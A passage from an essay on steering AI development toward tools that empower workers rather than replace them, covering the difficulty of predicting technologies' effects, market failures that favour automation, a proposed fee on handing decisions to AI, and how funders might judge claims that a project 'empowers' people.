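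One of Smith's examples shows how hard it is to judge a technology even in hindsight. The book lists Fritz Haber's artificial fertiliser among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity, because Haber and others used the same ideas to make chemical weapons. Smith replies that, by the most common estimates, nitrogen fertiliser keeps about half of the world's population alive. Officials will struggle to predict the effects of a prototype if leading economists still disagree about the value of fertiliser a century later.

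Military experts have made similar mistakes. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. As Sandberg tells it, Ufimtsev heard that his research had no significant military value, and censors who were looking for military uses let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that prediction is often unreliable but sometimes possible. It is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when improvements are gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. General-purpose models fit the first condition poorly, because displacement comes from how firms use them. They fit the second better in some fields, where researchers can track the length of tasks AI can complete alone. They spread fast, but a regulator can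 still observe what happens at the first hundred companies to adopt them before writing rules for the next thousand.

Drago replies differently, arguing that people have already steered AI. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who didn't expect a return, and Google published the research behind today's language models although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. This is good evidence that a few people can make a technology arrive sooner, but weaker evidence that they can choose what kind it becomes, since OpenAI's donors helped create models that others now use for nearly everything.

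So the objection is strongest against a funder who picks prototypes by predicting their effects on workers over 20 years. A government that taxes people and software at the same rate doesn't need such a prediction. It may be wrong about whether the tax will help, but it can measure what happens to employment and change the rate.

### What does the market fail to price?

Gans wants someone to first identify what the market gets wrong. He calls the nine policies unobjectionable ideas with no obvious connection to a bias against certain kinds of AI. Better expertise in government, for example, would be useful whether or not such a bias existed.

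Some of the other policies are more clearly connected to the problem they are meant to solve. If developers train models on workers' expertise without paying for it, automation looks cheaper than it is, and giving workers legal ownership of that expertise could correct this. If the tax system taxes labour more heavily than software, the government is causing the distortion and can remove it. Acemoglu and colleagues also suspect that leading AI companies favour automation because their businesses are built around selling it, and that start-ups follow because they hope to sell to those companies or be bought by them. Competition policy is at least aimed at those incentives.

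Acemoglu's later paper describes another possible failure. ETV Bharat reports his argument that businesses expect technology companies to offer only automation tools and plan accordingly, while technology companies expect businesses to want mostly automation and invest accordingly. Each side's expectation then confirms the other's, even if both would do better with tools that support workers. If he is right, a large public order for such tools could change both expectations, and might not have to be permanent. But technology companies may expect demand for automation simply because it is most profitable for their customers.

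The failure that matters most for agency resembles pollution. When someone hands a decision to AI, they may slightly reduce how much institutions depend on everyone else, and they don't pay for that harm. In the example with 1,000 people, each handover gives its user a gain of 10 but harms each person by 0.02, or 20 in total. A fee of 20 per handover would make people take the harm into account, and nobody would go ahead. If the harm were 0.005 per person, the fee would be 5 and everyone would go ahead. In both cases, the fee applies to the handover, regardless of which model is used.

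This would meet Gans's demand in principle, but setting the fee would be much harder than taxing carbon, because lost influence can't be measured in a unit like tonnes of carbon dioxide. The fee would also have to avoid deterring the pensioner who uses an AI agent to win his dispute with an energy supplier, since that use empowers him. A government might reasonably exempt individuals and charge large organisations, but that would be a political judgement about whose influence needs protecting.

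### When general progress counts as empowerment

The label "empowering" could also make general AI research look better than it is. Almost any improvement to a model helps somebody do something, so a company that trains a stronger model can describe it as a tool for people. OpenAI could truthfully say this of Astra, even though it also encouraged users to delegate more.

Some advocates of differential development have argued that superintelligence could itself be protective. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be good to get superintelligence early because it could help protect people from other technologies. Sandberg describes a later version of the argument, in which safe superintelligent AI should arrive before advanced nanotechnology, and notes that researchers still dispute it. In both versions, the aim is safety as well as speed, but if the most general technology of all can count as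 protective, the category excludes very little.

A funder can check a project's claim to empower people by asking applicants to test their method both with and without people, and by looking at what the project would produce. Suppose one team wants money to train a stronger medical model for nurses, and another wants to find out whether 2,000 nurses make better decisions if they see the model's answer before or after forming their own opinion. Anyone who wants to replace nurses could use the stronger model. The second team's findings would be of little use to a clinic without nurses, although hospitals could also learn from them how often a nurse improves on the model's answer.
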